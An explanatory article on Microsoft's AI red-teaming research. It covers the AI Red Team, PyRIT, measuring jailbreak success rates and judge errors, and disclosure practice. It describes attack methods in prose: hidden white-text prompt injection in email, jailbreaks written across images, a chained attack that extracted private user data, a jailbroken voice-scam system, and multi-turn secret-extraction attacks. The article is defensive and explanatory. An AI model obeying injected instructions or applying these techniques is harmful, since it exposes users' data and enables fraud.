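# Microsoft's research on red teaming, jailbreaks and prompt injection

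## Who does this research at Microsoft, and the terms it uses

Microsoft has red teamed AI systems since 2018, and it publishes much of what it finds. Red teaming means testing a system by acting as an attacker, or as an ordinary user who runs into a failure. Most of the published work concerns large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text and respond by generating more of it. These are the programs behind chatbots and assistants such as Microsoft's Copilot. Two attacks come up often. A jailbreak is input from a user that gets a model to do something its safety training or rules forbid. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that someone has hidden in an email, document or web page, and that a model reads and wrongly follows.

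In the July 2024 Microsoft article *Red teams think like hackers to help keep AI safe*, Ray traces the term "red team" to the Cold War, when the US Defense Department ran exercises in which red teams played the Soviets and blue teams played the United States and its allies. Computer security adopted the term a few decades ago. Microsoft's AI work also borrows much else from computer security, including its publishing habits and its idea of what counts as a good defence.

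### The four bodies

The AI Red Team, which is separate from the people who build the products, does most of the attacking. When it finds a problem, a measurement team estimates how serious it is, and the product's developers fix it. The red team publishes case studies, lists of the ways AI systems fail, and free software, of which the testing toolkit PyRIT is the best known. It ran 67 operations in 2024, as digit.fyi reported, and more than 100 in 2025, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), though these figures don't show how many flaws it found.

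Microsoft Research, the company's research division, publishes papers on attacks, defences and how to measure them. In April 2026 it published *Red-teaming a network of agents*, on what breaks when many AI agents interact. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with software tools as well as answering questions. Some of the division's findings appear on the company's security blog, such as those in *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026).

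Outsiders who find a flaw in a Microsoft product report it to the Microsoft Security Response Center (MSRC), which investigates it. Microsoft's *How MSRC coordinates vulnerability research and disclosure while building community* (2025) describes this work. The center pays bounties for some reports and publishes the scales it uses to rate them. It processed over 11,000 submissions in 2025.

The Office of Responsible AI works more on policy than on attacks. Microsoft lists it as one of three central governance bodies, along with the senior leadership and an internal committee called Aether. The office works with the AI Red Team to define which kinds of output count as harmful, and it reviews sensitive uses of AI before release, such as deciding who gets health care first. Between July 2025 and June 2026 it handled more than 450 such cases, over 30% of which involved agents or systems with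 similar autonomy.

All four belong to Microsoft, whose products they judge. The company has taken some steps to involve outsiders. Its *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, from July 2026, announced both unconditional gifts to 18 university laboratories and a network of specialists who can join in the testing.

### From spam filters to agents

Ram Shankar Siva Kumar formed the AI Red Team in 2018 as a group of cybersecurity experts. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) write in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that the team at first looked mainly for conventional security flaws and ways to evade classifiers. A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into categories, such as spam and not spam, and evading one means altering an input so that the classifier puts it in the wrong category. The alterations can be quite crude. Bullwinkel and colleagues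 cite an earlier study of fake login pages that got past a detector, often because the criminals had cropped, masked or stretched a company's logo.

Meanwhile, Forough Poursabzi led another group of Microsoft researchers that asked whether the output of generative models might harm people. The groups merged, and the combined team added a neuroscientist, a linguist and a national security specialist. By 2024 its members spoke 17 languages between them.

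Microsoft used the new arrangement on a large scale for Bing Chat, which it released in February 2023 and which combined a search engine with GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. According to an account Microsoft gave that August, dozens of security and responsible AI experts spent hundreds of hours probing Bing Chat before its release, after others had tested GPT-4 by itself. The experts probing Bing Chat acted as ordinary users as well as attackers, because a chatbot can produce vile content even when the user hasn't tried to elicit it.

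Later assistants could access files, databases and other software, and then began to act for their users. A successful attack on such a system can move money or data, whereas an attack on a plain chatbot produces only text. Microsoft (2026) added seven categories to its list of agent failures in June, after twelve months of testing agents already in use. The team's work now also covers alignment failures, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions without an attacker prompting it.

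### One stream of text

Both jailbreaks and prompt injections exploit the way a chat model receives its input. The developer writes a system prompt, which contains standing instructions on what the model is for and what it must not do. The application puts this text first, then adds the user's message and any document it fetches for the task. The model receives all of this as one continuous stream of text and generates a continuation. Labels usually mark where each part begins, but they are part of the same stream. The model has learned to give the system prompt priority, but nothing in its design forces it to.

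Bullwinkel and colleagues conclude that anyone who gives a model untrusted input should assume the model can produce any output, including any private information in the input.

Suppose a company gives its staff an assistant that reads and drafts email, with a system prompt that forbids threats. An employee who wants to frighten a colleague tells the assistant that it is playing a villain in a film, and it writes the threatening letter. In this jailbreak, the attacker is the user, and the victim is the colleague and perhaps also the company.

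A different employee asks the same assistant to summarize the morning's mail. One message, from a scammer, contains an instruction in white text on a white background. The employee cannot see it, but the model processes it like any other text and adds a link to a malicious site to the summary. This is an indirect prompt injection, which Microsoft also calls a cross-prompt injection attack, or XPIA. The attacker never used the assistant, and the victim is the user, who made an ordinary request.

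In *Safeguarding AI against ‘jailbreaks’ and other prompt attacks*, a Microsoft article from December 2024, Ho considers the indirect attack the greater risk because it can give an outsider access to privileged information. It is also hard to avoid, because an assistant that never read untrusted mail would be safe from scammers but of little use.

The two cases also have different results. The malicious link leads to a security breach, either stolen data or malware on the employee's computer. The threatening letter is what Microsoft calls a responsible AI harm, a category that covers harmful output such as hate speech, self-harm content and bias. The technique alone does not determine the type of harm, since a hidden instruction might merely make the assistant rude. The Security Response Center classifies cases by their impact. Microsoft rates an injection as critical if it lets an attacker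 take another user's data without the user clicking on anything, but it gives harmful content no severity rating and decides only whether the content is in scope for investigation.

There are reasons to treat security flaws and harmful output differently. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that a security flaw is usually reproducible and explainable, and that its severity is fairly easy to assess. With harmful output, the tester often does not know how likely it is to recur or why it happened, and people disagree about what is harmful. To test an image generator for gender bias, the AI Red Team had to send each prompt 50 times and label the people in the pictures by hand.

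### Counting successes

Papers on attacks mostly report an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts, or of forbidden tasks, on which the attack works. A judge decides whether the attack worked. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) define a judge as a function that takes a request and a response and returns 1 for success or 0 for failure. The judge can be a person or a search for certain phrases. Much recent research uses a judge model, a second language model that scores the output of the model being attacked.

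If a tester sends each of 50 forbidden requests to a model once and the judge marks 10 responses as successes, the success rate is 20%. The tester then sends the same requests to the same model five times each, and counts a request as a success if the judge marks any of its five responses as one. If every attempt has the same independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. With *p* = 0.2 and *K* = 5, that is about 67%.

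The success rate after repeated attempts also depends on how much the chance of success varies between requests. If ten of fifty requests always work and the other forty never do, the rate is 20% after one attempt and still 20% after a thousand.

Chouldechova and colleagues show how much the number of attempts can affect a jailbreak's measured success rate. An earlier study reported 89% for its own jailbreak and 31% for a rival, but its own jailbreak had 392 responses per request to choose from and the rival had one. With 392 attempts, a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unaltered requests, 50 times each, to the 2023 model Llama 2, at a setting that makes its answers more random, and got a success rate of 83%. The best purpose-built jailbreak in another study had reported 88% on that model, with a somewhat different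 judge. Llama 2 is long out of date, but the arithmetic applies to any model whose answers vary, and a jailbreak's success rate means little unless it clearly beats plain repetition. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) accounts for this by giving two competing methods the same limit of five responses and separately resending the requests in their original wording.

*The Great Pretender* (2026) instead counts a request as a success only if every attempt works, so the rate falls as attempts increase. For the requests above that succeed 20% of the time, the chance that all five attempts work is 0.2^5, or about 0.03%. A tester can use this figure to judge how dependable the attack is. For an attacker who needs only one success, the relevant figure is the 67% chance that at least one attempt works.

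Then there are the judge's mistakes. Suppose 10 of the 50 responses really are harmful, and the judge catches 90% of those but also flags 10% of the harmless ones. On average it will report 9 + 4 = 13 successes, a rate of 26% where the truth is 20%. Written out, with α for the true rate:

expected rate = (share of real successes caught) × α + (share of failures wrongly flagged) × (1 − α)

Judges' errors vary from model to model, which can distort comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each. Because the judge errs in different directions, one system scores 46% and the other 60%, so the second wrongly looks more dangerous. They also mention a real instance in which Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model, had a safe way of responding that judges often mistook for a harmful one. The AI Red Team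 trusts judge models to spot hate speech but calls in specialists for medicine, cybersecurity and weapons.

### Telling the maker first

A published attack helps attackers as well as defenders, so under responsible disclosure the finder first tells the product's maker privately, either directly or through a coordinator. The finder withholds the details until the maker has tested a fix, and a wait of about 90 days is common. The maker keeps the finder informed and may give public credit when the fix comes out. If criminals are already using the flaw, both sides go public early so that customers can protect themselves. Microsoft calls this process coordinated vulnerability disclosure, a name it adopted in *Announcing Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010). Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* sets out the steps and applies them to harmful content as well as software flaws.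 According to Microsoft's *Setting the standard for vulnerability response*, the company does not ask outside researchers for secrecy agreements, and they may discuss known flaws openly.

Some researchers do not accept this arrangement. In spring 2026, someone released several working attacks on Windows and other Microsoft software without warning the company. Microsoft responded by defending coordination in *A shared responsibility* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Condemns "Uncoordinated" Zero Day Disclosures* quotes the company as calling the release of attack code for unpatched flaws "never justifiable". Microsoft also invoked its Digital Crimes Unit, and *Policy Pulse* (2026) reports that people who work on disclosure reacted badly.

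Those were conventional flaws, which a patch can close for good. A model's developer can usually only make a jailbreak less likely to work, so the end of the waiting period gives less assurance of a fix than it does for Windows.

### An attacker, a weakness, an impact, a fix and a cost

Bullwinkel and colleagues describe all their findings using one set of security terms. In the example of the scammer's email, the system is the assistant and the actor is the scammer. The weakness is that the model does not reliably tell instructions from data, and the impact is whatever the link does to the employee's computer. The last term is the fix, and a single weakness may need several. When planning a test, the team works backwards from the impact to the routes an attacker might take, so that it doesn't spend weeks on clever attacks that would harm nobody.

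This way of thinking also lowers the standard that a defence has to meet. Security engineers, who do not expect to build an unbreakable system, try to make an attack cost more than it brings in. Bullwinkel and colleagues think AI developers are in the same position, citing a theoretical result that if a model has any chance of producing an output, some long enough prompt will draw it out. They expect layers of defence to mostly contain prompt injection, as they have the buffer overflow, a memory error that plagued software in the early 2000s.

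An attack that succeeds with probability *p* takes 1/*p* attempts on average, so a defence that cuts the success rate from 20% to 1% raises the average from 5 attempts to 100. That will discourage someone typing each attempt by hand, but a script can easily make that many overnight unless the provider notices the failures and blocks the account.

The scheme fits less well when nobody is attacking the system. The AI Red Team has tested how chatbots respond to people in distress, and Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful output is probably worse when an innocent user comes across it than when an attacker extracts it. They allow for this by counting ordinary users as actors. But in these cases there is no attack to make harder, so the fix has to change how the system behaves in normal use.

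## What Microsoft learned from testing a hundred AI products

Bullwinkel and colleagues published a paper in January 2025 on the AI Red Team's general lessons from testing a hundred products. From 2021 to October 2024, the team ran more than 80 operations on over 100 products. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, 45% of these were apps and features, 24% models, 16% plugins and 15% copilots. About three quarters were therefore systems that developers had built around a model, with databases, filters and other software attached, and several of the lessons follow from that.

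As chatbots and image generators spread after 2021, a growing share of operations tested for harmful content. Bullwinkel and colleagues give the yearly shares only in a bar chart. The chart counts operations by what the team was looking for, so it gives little information about what the team found.

### One email, part by part

The scammer's email also fits the more detailed parts of the threat model, the team's standard set of terms for describing an attack. The *system* is the whole product: the model, its access to the mailbox, and the window where the employee reads the summary. The *actor* is the scammer, who has no account on the system and can only send mail to it.

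The team borrows three more terms from computer security to describe how the attack proceeds, and takes many of its labels from public catalogues of attacks such as MITRE ATLAS. A *tactic* is a stage of the attack. Here the scammer has to get text in front of the model, and then get the model to disregard its standing instructions. A *technique* is the method, here an indirect prompt injection. The *procedure* is the series of steps another tester would follow to reproduce the attack: write an innocent-looking message, hide an instruction in it to output a certain link, send it, and ask the assistant for a summary.

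The *weakness* is again that the model confuses instructions with data, and the *impact* depends on the link. The red team's job stops there, because the product's developers choose the *mitigation*. They could strip out invisible text, but a visible instruction might work just as well. They could forbid links in summaries, which would prevent this impact but leave the weakness in place. If the assistant can later send email, the same weakness will have a much worse impact.

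### Simple attacks on whole systems

Before an operation, the team asks what the system can do and where people will use it. A large model, for example, can often decode and follow a harmful request written in Base64, a standard way of rewriting text as a string of letters, digits and symbols. A small model may not understand it, so testing it with encoded requests would waste time. When the team tested Microsoft's Phi-3 models, the larger ones generally followed instructions better, which makes a model more useful but may also make it easier to jailbreak. The team considers the setting because the same model carries far more risk when it summarizes patient records than when it helps someone write fiction.

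Much academic research on attacks uses gradients, which show how changes to a model's input would shift its output. An attacker with full access to the model's parameters can use gradients to search for a string, often gibberish, that forces the desired answer. This takes a lot of computing, and most commercial products don't give outsiders that access. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that basic methods often work as well, and sometimes better.

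One of their five case studies concerns a model that takes a picture and a question and answers in text. The model usually refused typed requests for help with something illegal, but it often complied when a tester sent an image with the instructions written across it. SC Media reports that in the published example, the model gave advice on identity theft. Bullwinkel and colleagues blame insufficient safety training, which had evidently covered typed requests better than pictures of text.

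In another operation, the testers combined several weaknesses, writing every prompt by hand. They first used prompts in a language that is rare in training data to get the system to reveal some of its internal functions. They then used an indirect injection to make it write a script that called those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. A test of the model alone would have missed this attack, because the damage depended on what the rest of the system allowed the model's output to do.

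These examples are not a controlled comparison, because Bullwinkel and colleagues do not run hand-written and gradient-based attacks against the same products and count the successes. If a team mostly tries simple attacks, most of its successes will come from them. Their claim that gradient-based attacks are less practical is better supported. An attacker who can't see a model's parameters has to find a string that works on an open model and hope that it transfers.

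Another case study has little to do with AI. A video-processing product used an old version of FFmpeg, a free program that handles video files. An attacker could upload a specially made video that caused the server to send requests to other machines on the internal network, which outsiders cannot reach directly. This is called server-side request forgery, and in this product it could also have given the attacker higher privileges. The developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network.

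The team put this point more bluntly in a talk in India in 2024. Its abstract, in Thinkst's *Lessons Learned from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Applications* (2024), ranks traditional security failures above prompt injection and mentions login credentials left in Copilot's source code. A language model can also worsen an old mistake, such as giving a program too much power over a database, by letting users exploit it in plain English. The abstract describes how a simple jailbreak could have deleted tables from a live database where Copilot was on.

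### Harms that no benchmark covers

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a rule for scoring the answers. Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that red teaming differs from benchmarking, because a benchmark can only measure harms that people have already thought of. For example, language models had been growing more persuasive, and the team wanted to know what a scammer could do with one.

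The testers jailbroke a leading model by telling it in the prompt that nobody would be harmed and describing some persuasion techniques. They connected it to a speech-to-text program and a text-to-speech program with a lifelike voice so that it could talk with a victim aloud. All the parts were readily available, so the operation showed that a scammer could build such a system. Bullwinkel and colleagues do not report testing how many people it would fool.

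Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives a more exact account of where benchmarks run out. Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model produces a certain harm on 1% of prompts or on only half that many, and sees none in 520 prompts, the size of a popular test set called AdvBench. The result multiplies the odds of the higher rate by

[(1 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.005)]^520 ≈ 0.07

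That shifts the odds about fourteen to one towards the safer answer, which is good evidence. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same clean result shifts the odds by only about 1.3 to one, which is very little. A tenfold shift would then take about 4,600 prompts without a failure, and each further tenfold drop in the rates multiplies that number by ten. Benchmarks therefore work well for common harms but very poorly for rare, catastrophic ones.

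Skilled attackers can do better. Kaur imagines an attack that works nine times in ten on an unsafe model and one time in ten on a safe one. If that attack fails once, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold, as much as they would after about 4,400 clean prompts at the 0.1% rate. These success rates are illustrative, and Microsoft has published no comparable figures for its own testers. A tester would learn nothing from the failure of an attack that breaks safe and unsafe models equally often, however high its success rate. This matters for the simple jailbreaks that Bullwinkel and colleagues favor, because they report that some work on a wide range of models.

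The team built a toolkit, PyRIT, to automate testing and send far more prompts than people could write. But Bullwinkel and colleagues want people to decide what to test and to judge the difficult answers. They stress subject knowledge, familiarity with a culture, and a sense of how a reply would feel to the reader. That last skill matters most in the case study of a chatbot and a user in distress, where testers held long conversations while playing someone who voiced depressive thoughts or an intention to self-harm. A reply can make matters worse for such a person even if it contains nothing a filter would flag. Red teaming also exposes testers to a lot of disturbing material, and the team thinks they should be able to step away from it and get support.

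In the remaining case study, testers checked an image generator for gender bias. They wrote prompts about people in everyday situations, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without specifying anyone's gender. They generated 50 images per prompt because one picture of a female secretary wouldn't prove bias. If 45 of the 50 secretaries were women, the generator's underlying rate of female secretaries would probably be between about 79% and 96%. Fifty images are therefore enough to reveal a strong skew, but testers could easily miss a mild one. They would also have to decide what the right rate is. Most secretaries in many countries are women, and people disagree about whether a generator should reproduce that imbalance, reduce it, or show equal numbers of men and women.

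### Why the work never ends

Bullwinkel and colleagues worded their eighth lesson more strongly in an earlier abstract for the NeurIPS conference, where they wrote that AI safety and security will never be "solved". In the 2025 paper, they claim only that the work of securing AI systems will never be complete. They support this by citing a theorem about prompts that bring out unwanted behavior, which Wolf, Avnery and colleagues proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2023).

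They treat a model as a mixture of two sources of text, a badly behaved one, P₋, and a well-behaved one, P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Safety training makes α, the weight of the bad source, very small. But a prompt changes the weights. Each sentence in the style of the bad source is evidence that the text comes from that source, so the model becomes more likely to continue in the same style. Let β measure how strongly one sentence separates the two sources, and let ε be the gap that may remain between the model's behavior and that of the bad source. A prompt of this many sentences is then enough:

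(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

If α is about one in 500 million, β is 10 and ε is 0.1, the formula gives 2.4 sentences. If further training makes the bad source a thousand times less likely, the result rises to 3.1. The length grows only with the logarithm of 1/α, so an attacker may need less than one extra sentence to overcome a large improvement in ordinary behavior.

The value of β here lies within the range that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Meta's Llama models. They used a prompt of about three sentences to make a chat version of Llama 2 disagreeable. They could not extract the model's real components, so they trained a second copy to behave badly and used text it generated as the prompt. Disagreeableness is very different from usable instructions for a weapon, which the model may not have learned. The theorem also assumes that training has left some of the bad behavior in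 place. It covers only a model on its own, without filters or a provider who closes suspicious accounts.

Bullwinkel and colleagues also cite experimental support from *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (Geiping, Shu and colleagues, 2024). Strings that looked like gibberish made a small Llama 2 model return a chosen web address or reveal its system prompt. Geiping and colleagues found the strings with a gradient-based search, the kind of attack that the AI Red Team thinks few real attackers will bother with. The experiment shows that such inputs exist, but gives little idea of how easily an ordinary criminal could find one.

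Filters around the model have theoretical limits too. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) imagine an attacker who locks a harmful request inside a mathematical puzzle that takes a set amount of computing to open. The model has time to solve the puzzle, but a filter that must run much faster does not, and under standard cryptographic assumptions it cannot tell the prompt from a harmless one. Ball and colleagues concede that the model's behavior in their proof is contrived. Their result rules out a general guarantee for fast filters but doesn't show how well filters work against the attacks people actually use.

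The red team's argument depends on what an attack costs, but none of this gives that cost. Suppose each attempt costs an attacker *c*, works with probability *p*, and brings in *V* when it works. A success then costs *c*/*p* on average, and the attack pays only if *V* is larger. At 10 cents an attempt and a 1% success rate, a success costs $10. That would deter a spammer who makes $2 from each victim, but not a thief who is after a company's payroll.

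Attacks take less effort once someone has found a jailbreak that works reliably, because others can copy it. Bullwinkel and colleagues observe that hand-written jailbreaks circulate widely on online forums, so defenders have to fix them faster than they spread. The paper recommends repeated rounds of attack and repair, called a break-fix cycle, which Microsoft used on its Phi-3 models. It also looks to the law, which can make attacks riskier by punishing attackers and harder by requiring companies to secure their products.

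An attacker's gain is also a poor guide to the harm an attack causes. Some people jailbreak models for fun and enjoy the difficulty. Someone who wants help with a weapon may spend almost any amount of money or effort, and the damage to everyone else would far exceed what that person gains. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't say how much any of their attacks cost or how much any defense raised that cost. Making attacks unprofitable is a sensible aim for engineers, but the paper doesn't show that anyone has achieved it.

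### The comparison with buffer overflows

Bullwinkel and colleagues expect prompt injection to follow the same course as the buffer overflow, which still happens but is now much harder to exploit. In a buffer overflow, a program copies more data into a block of memory than the block can hold. The excess spills into neighboring memory, where an attacker can use it to change which instruction the computer runs next. Prompt injection is similar in that something that should only be data ends up controlling the machine. Engineers reduced the overflow problem in layers. Programmers moved to languages that check the size of every copy, and makers of chips and operating systems added ways to mark memory as data that the processor must not execute.

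Those defenses work because a block of memory has a definite size, and a program can check whether a copy exceeds it. Nobody has an equally definite test for whether a model has obeyed the wrong text, because the answer depends on what the text means and what the user wanted. An employee may well want the assistant to follow the instructions in the boss's email. A processor also enforces the mark on data memory every time, whereas a language model receives its labels in the same stream as everything else and has only learned to follow them most of the time.

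The repairs also differ, because a patch can close an overflow for good, whereas retraining a model usually just makes a failure rarer and may move the problem elsewhere. Thinkst gives an example from the team's talk, in which the harder developers tried to keep a facial recognition model from using faces, the more it relied on clothing. The comparison works better for defenses outside the model. If the software always asks the user before an assistant sends money, that rule applies whatever the model outputs.

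### What the paper leaves out

Outside critics had doubts about AI red teaming before Microsoft's paper appeared. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises, including Microsoft's test of Bing Chat, surveyed 104 research papers, and found no agreement on what red teaming is, what it should test, or how to judge its success. Companies had no common reporting standard, and only half of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behavior. Details of the fixes were often missing, so outsiders could not tell whether the developers had dealt with the risks.

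All six exercises uncovered problems, but no company held back the model as a result. Feffer and colleagues suspect that an internal team may never recommend doing so, because its employer wants to release the product. They say that offering red teaming as the answer to every worry about AI "verges on security theater". But they still see some value in it, since every exercise brought out harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed.

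The loose definitions have persisted in research. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that only 5 developed their own definition of harm, while 23 gave none. They also ran eight automatic judges over the same responses from two older Llama models. One judge rated Llama 2 more vulnerable, at 4.4% against 1.9% for Llama 3. Another rated Llama 3 more vulnerable, at 7.7% against 3.5%, largely because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. The only human annotator found little difference, with 4.2% for Llama 2 and 5.0% for Llama 3. A company that used a single judge could have reported either model as safer, though the first judge's gap could be due to chance.

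Microsoft's paper answers some of these objections. Its threat model requires testers to state who is attacking what, and with what result, and Bullwinkel and colleagues list common reporting standards among their open questions. But the paper discloses very little about results. It gives no failure rates or count of the flaws the team found, and it describes a fix in only one of its five case studies, the one on the video tool. It names the Phi models but not most of the tested products. The abstract of the 2024 talk disclosed more, naming Bing Copilot, Security Copilot, Microsoft 365 Copilot, GPT-4 and the image generator DALL-E.

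Some of these omissions are reasonable. Details of an unfixed flaw help attackers. Chouldechova and colleagues, who also work at Microsoft, note that red teaming has traditionally produced qualitative information. Success rates from 80 operations with different aims would not be comparable either. But Microsoft could have published how many serious flaws the team found, and how many developers fixed before release, without helping anyone attack a product. Feffer and colleagues make a similar point about publishing the cost of an exercise and the risks it left untested. The case studies are good evidence that certain failures can happen, but readers have to rely on the team's own account of how common they are.

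### Bringing in outsiders

The paper also left open how to adapt red teaming to other languages and cultures, perhaps with help from people of many backgrounds. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) says that most company employees who do this work have limited knowledge of linguistics, history, law or ethics. Microsoft's team had hired a linguist and a neuroscientist, but no single company can cover every language and specialty.

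In July 2026 Microsoft responded with the External Red Team Alliance, or EXTRA. It gave gifts to 18 university laboratories across six continents. Some study how attackers can manipulate AI systems, and others how AI could help defenders. The alliance's specialists will also take part in Microsoft's own tests, covering areas where its staff lack expertise, such as a regional language or an unusual kind of attack. Microsoft now says outside expertise is often "essential" to red teaming.

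The gifts come without conditions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Launches Flurry of AI Security Initiatives to Combat AI-Enabled Threats*, so the laboratories can choose their own questions and owe Microsoft no particular results. The gifts are also modest. A University of Washington laboratory received $25,000, according to *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026). If the others got about the same, the total was around $450,000.

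A laboratory with an unrestricted gift can publish freely, but the gift alone doesn't give it access to Microsoft's unreleased products or past findings. The specialists will have closer access to the products, though Microsoft's announcement includes no rules for publishing their findings. Feffer and colleagues had warned that outside testers may be more willing to recommend blocking a release but often lack the power to block it. The announcement doesn't give the alliance's members any say over releases.

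## PyRIT and the automation of red teaming

In February 2024, Microsoft's AI Red Team released PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Toolkit, as free software that anyone can run and alter. Gary Lopez created it. According to Microsoft (2024), PyRIT began as a set of one-off scripts that the team wrote in 2022, when it started testing generative systems.

Microsoft already had a tool called Counterfit, which it released in 2021 to automate attacks on older kinds of machine learning. An attack on a spam filter is easy to check because the message either reaches the inbox or doesn't, and sending it again will usually give the same result. A chatbot's reply is free text that someone has to read, and the same message may bring a different reply next time. Microsoft still found Counterfit useful for the older systems but decided it needed a new tool for chatbots.

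There are also far more messages to try. If a tester disguises each of 50 forbidden requests in 20 ways and sends every version five times, they send 5,000 messages. At two minutes to send each one and read the reply, the job takes 167 hours, or about four working weeks.

### One test from start to finish

PyRIT consists of parts that a tester can swap and combine. Suppose a company has a recipe assistant whose system prompt contains a secret word, "marmalade", and forbids the assistant to reveal it. The tester wants to know whether a user can get the word out. (One of PyRIT's first demonstrations used a similar game, called Gandalf.)

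The *target* is whatever PyRIT sends messages to, in this case the recipe assistant. Microsoft's *PyRIT* lists connections to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others, and the toolkit can also operate a web page through a browser. A target can be something other than a model, such as a company's file storage. To test an indirect prompt injection, PyRIT can put a poisoned document in that storage and then have a second target, the assistant, read it.

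The *prompt dataset* holds what the tester wants to try. Here it needs only one objective, to make the assistant reveal its secret word. It can also hold templates, which are ready-made texts with a gap for the objective. Microsoft filled the first release with jailbreaks that were already well known and public.

A *converter* changes a message before PyRIT sends it. It might translate the message, rephrase it, or lay the text over a picture. Testers can stack converters, for example to translate a request into Welsh and then turn the Welsh text into an image.

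The *attack strategy* combines these parts. A single-turn attack sends one message and scores the reply, while a multi-turn attack spans a conversation. PyRIT includes several published multi-turn attacks, among them Crescendo, which its inventors automated as Crescendomation.

In many multi-turn attacks, a second language model acts as the attacker. PyRIT gives this model the objective, and the model writes an opening message, perhaps a friendly question about breakfast. PyRIT runs the message through the converters, sends it to the recipe assistant, and passes the reply to the *scorer*. The scorer returns "false" because the assistant has only suggested toast. The attacking model receives the reply and the score, then writes a new message asking for a crossword clue to the secret word. This time the assistant mentions a breakfast spread made from oranges.

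Whether that counts as a success depends on the scorer. Song (2026) recalls in *Scoring Scorers* that PyRIT at first just searched replies for a password, or for a word such as "Sorry" that suggested a refusal. A search for "marmalade" would return "false" here, although any reader could work out the word. A judge model would probably return "true", and PyRIT would end the conversation. If the assistant had made up a secret word, a judge model that didn't know the real one might wrongly return "true".

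*Memory* is a database of every message, reply and score. The attack needs it during the conversation because a chat model has to receive the earlier messages again with each new one. The tester can use it afterwards to see how the assistant revealed the word. Microsoft warns in its current documentation that tests won't always divide this neatly, since one attack may have several targets and a scorer may need to call a model.

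### When the scorer is wrong

Judge models improved on word searches, but the AI Red Team soon noticed that they made mistakes. According to Song, the judges sometimes flagged replies that were off topic, or that sounded dangerous but weren't. They also missed harmful material that came with polite words and disclaimers. To measure these errors, the team and some outside specialists spent months collecting several hundred replies and grading them by hand.

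Microsoft's *Scorer Metrics* compares ten scorer configurations with those human grades. Two of them use OpenAI's GPT-4o. The refusal scorer checks whether the reply is a refusal and counts everything else as a success, while the direct scorer judges whether the reply achieved the objective. Microsoft gives each scorer's accuracy, precision (the share of reported successes that are real) and recall (the share of real successes that it catches). These figures and their margins of error imply a set of about 395 replies, 191 of which people had graded as successes.

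| | Refusal scorer | Direct scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Successes caught, out of 191 | 183 | 105 |
| Failures wrongly counted as successes, out of 204 | 58 | 16 |
| Measured success rate, where people found 48% | 61% | 31% |
| Expected measured rate, if the true rate were 5% | 32% | 10% |

A company could therefore report an attack success rate of either 61% or 31% for the same replies, with the same model as judge. A different configuration of the direct scorer caught 70% of the successful attacks instead of 55%, so the wording of the judge's instructions probably matters a good deal.

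The last row of the table is more worrying for anyone who tests a well-defended product. When real successes are rare, even a small share of failures wrongly flagged as successes can far outnumber them. PyRIT automatically labels the scorer that has the highest F1, a kind of average of precision and recall, and of the ten scorers that is the refusal scorer. But Microsoft calculated the refusal scorer's F1 on replies of which almost half were successes. If only 5% of replies were successes, only about 15% of the successes it reports would be real.

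A tester who knows the error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (measured rate − share of failures wrongly flagged) / (share of successes caught − share of failures wrongly flagged)

For the refusal scorer, a measured rate of 31.8% gives a true rate of 5%. This estimate depends heavily on the error rates staying the same from one product to another. If the scorer wrongly counts 25% of failures as successes on the new product, rather than 28.4%, the same measurement gives a true rate of nearly 10%. Such a shift is quite likely, because the scorer counts any rambling or off-topic reply as a success, and some assistants ramble more than others.

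Conversations make the problem worse because the scorer can err after every reply. The direct scorer wrongly marks about 8% of failed attacks as successes. If its mistakes were independent, it would report a success in 56% of ten-turn conversations with an assistant that never gives in. The real figure should be lower, because replies within a conversation resemble each other and the mistakes are probably not independent. A mistaken "true" also ends the attack, so PyRIT may stop just before the assistant would have given in.

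The severity of harmful content is harder to score on some subjects than on others. Microsoft measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. GPT-4o and the human graders reached 0.85 on violence but only 0.49 on exploits, or ways of attacking software. The model's exploit scores were off by an average of 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1, more than a full step on the underlying five-point scale. Disagreement among the human graders may account for some of this.

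Exploits are probably harder to grade than violent passages, which most adults can recognize. The grader has to know whether the code would run, and one wrong command can make a frightening answer useless. The research organization RAND tested automatic graders on several sets of tasks, including some in biology, and found that a simple method with a single scoring guide matched or beat non-experts in several cases. This supports replacing lay graders with a model. But lay graders can't tell whether a laboratory procedure would work either, so the AI Red Team still needs its specialists for such subjects.

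### How much time it saves

Microsoft's best-known evidence that PyRIT speeds up red teaming comes from one test of a Copilot system. The testers chose a category of harm, generated several thousand malicious prompts and scored the output, all in "hours instead of weeks". Microsoft did not give exact times or say how many real failures the test found.

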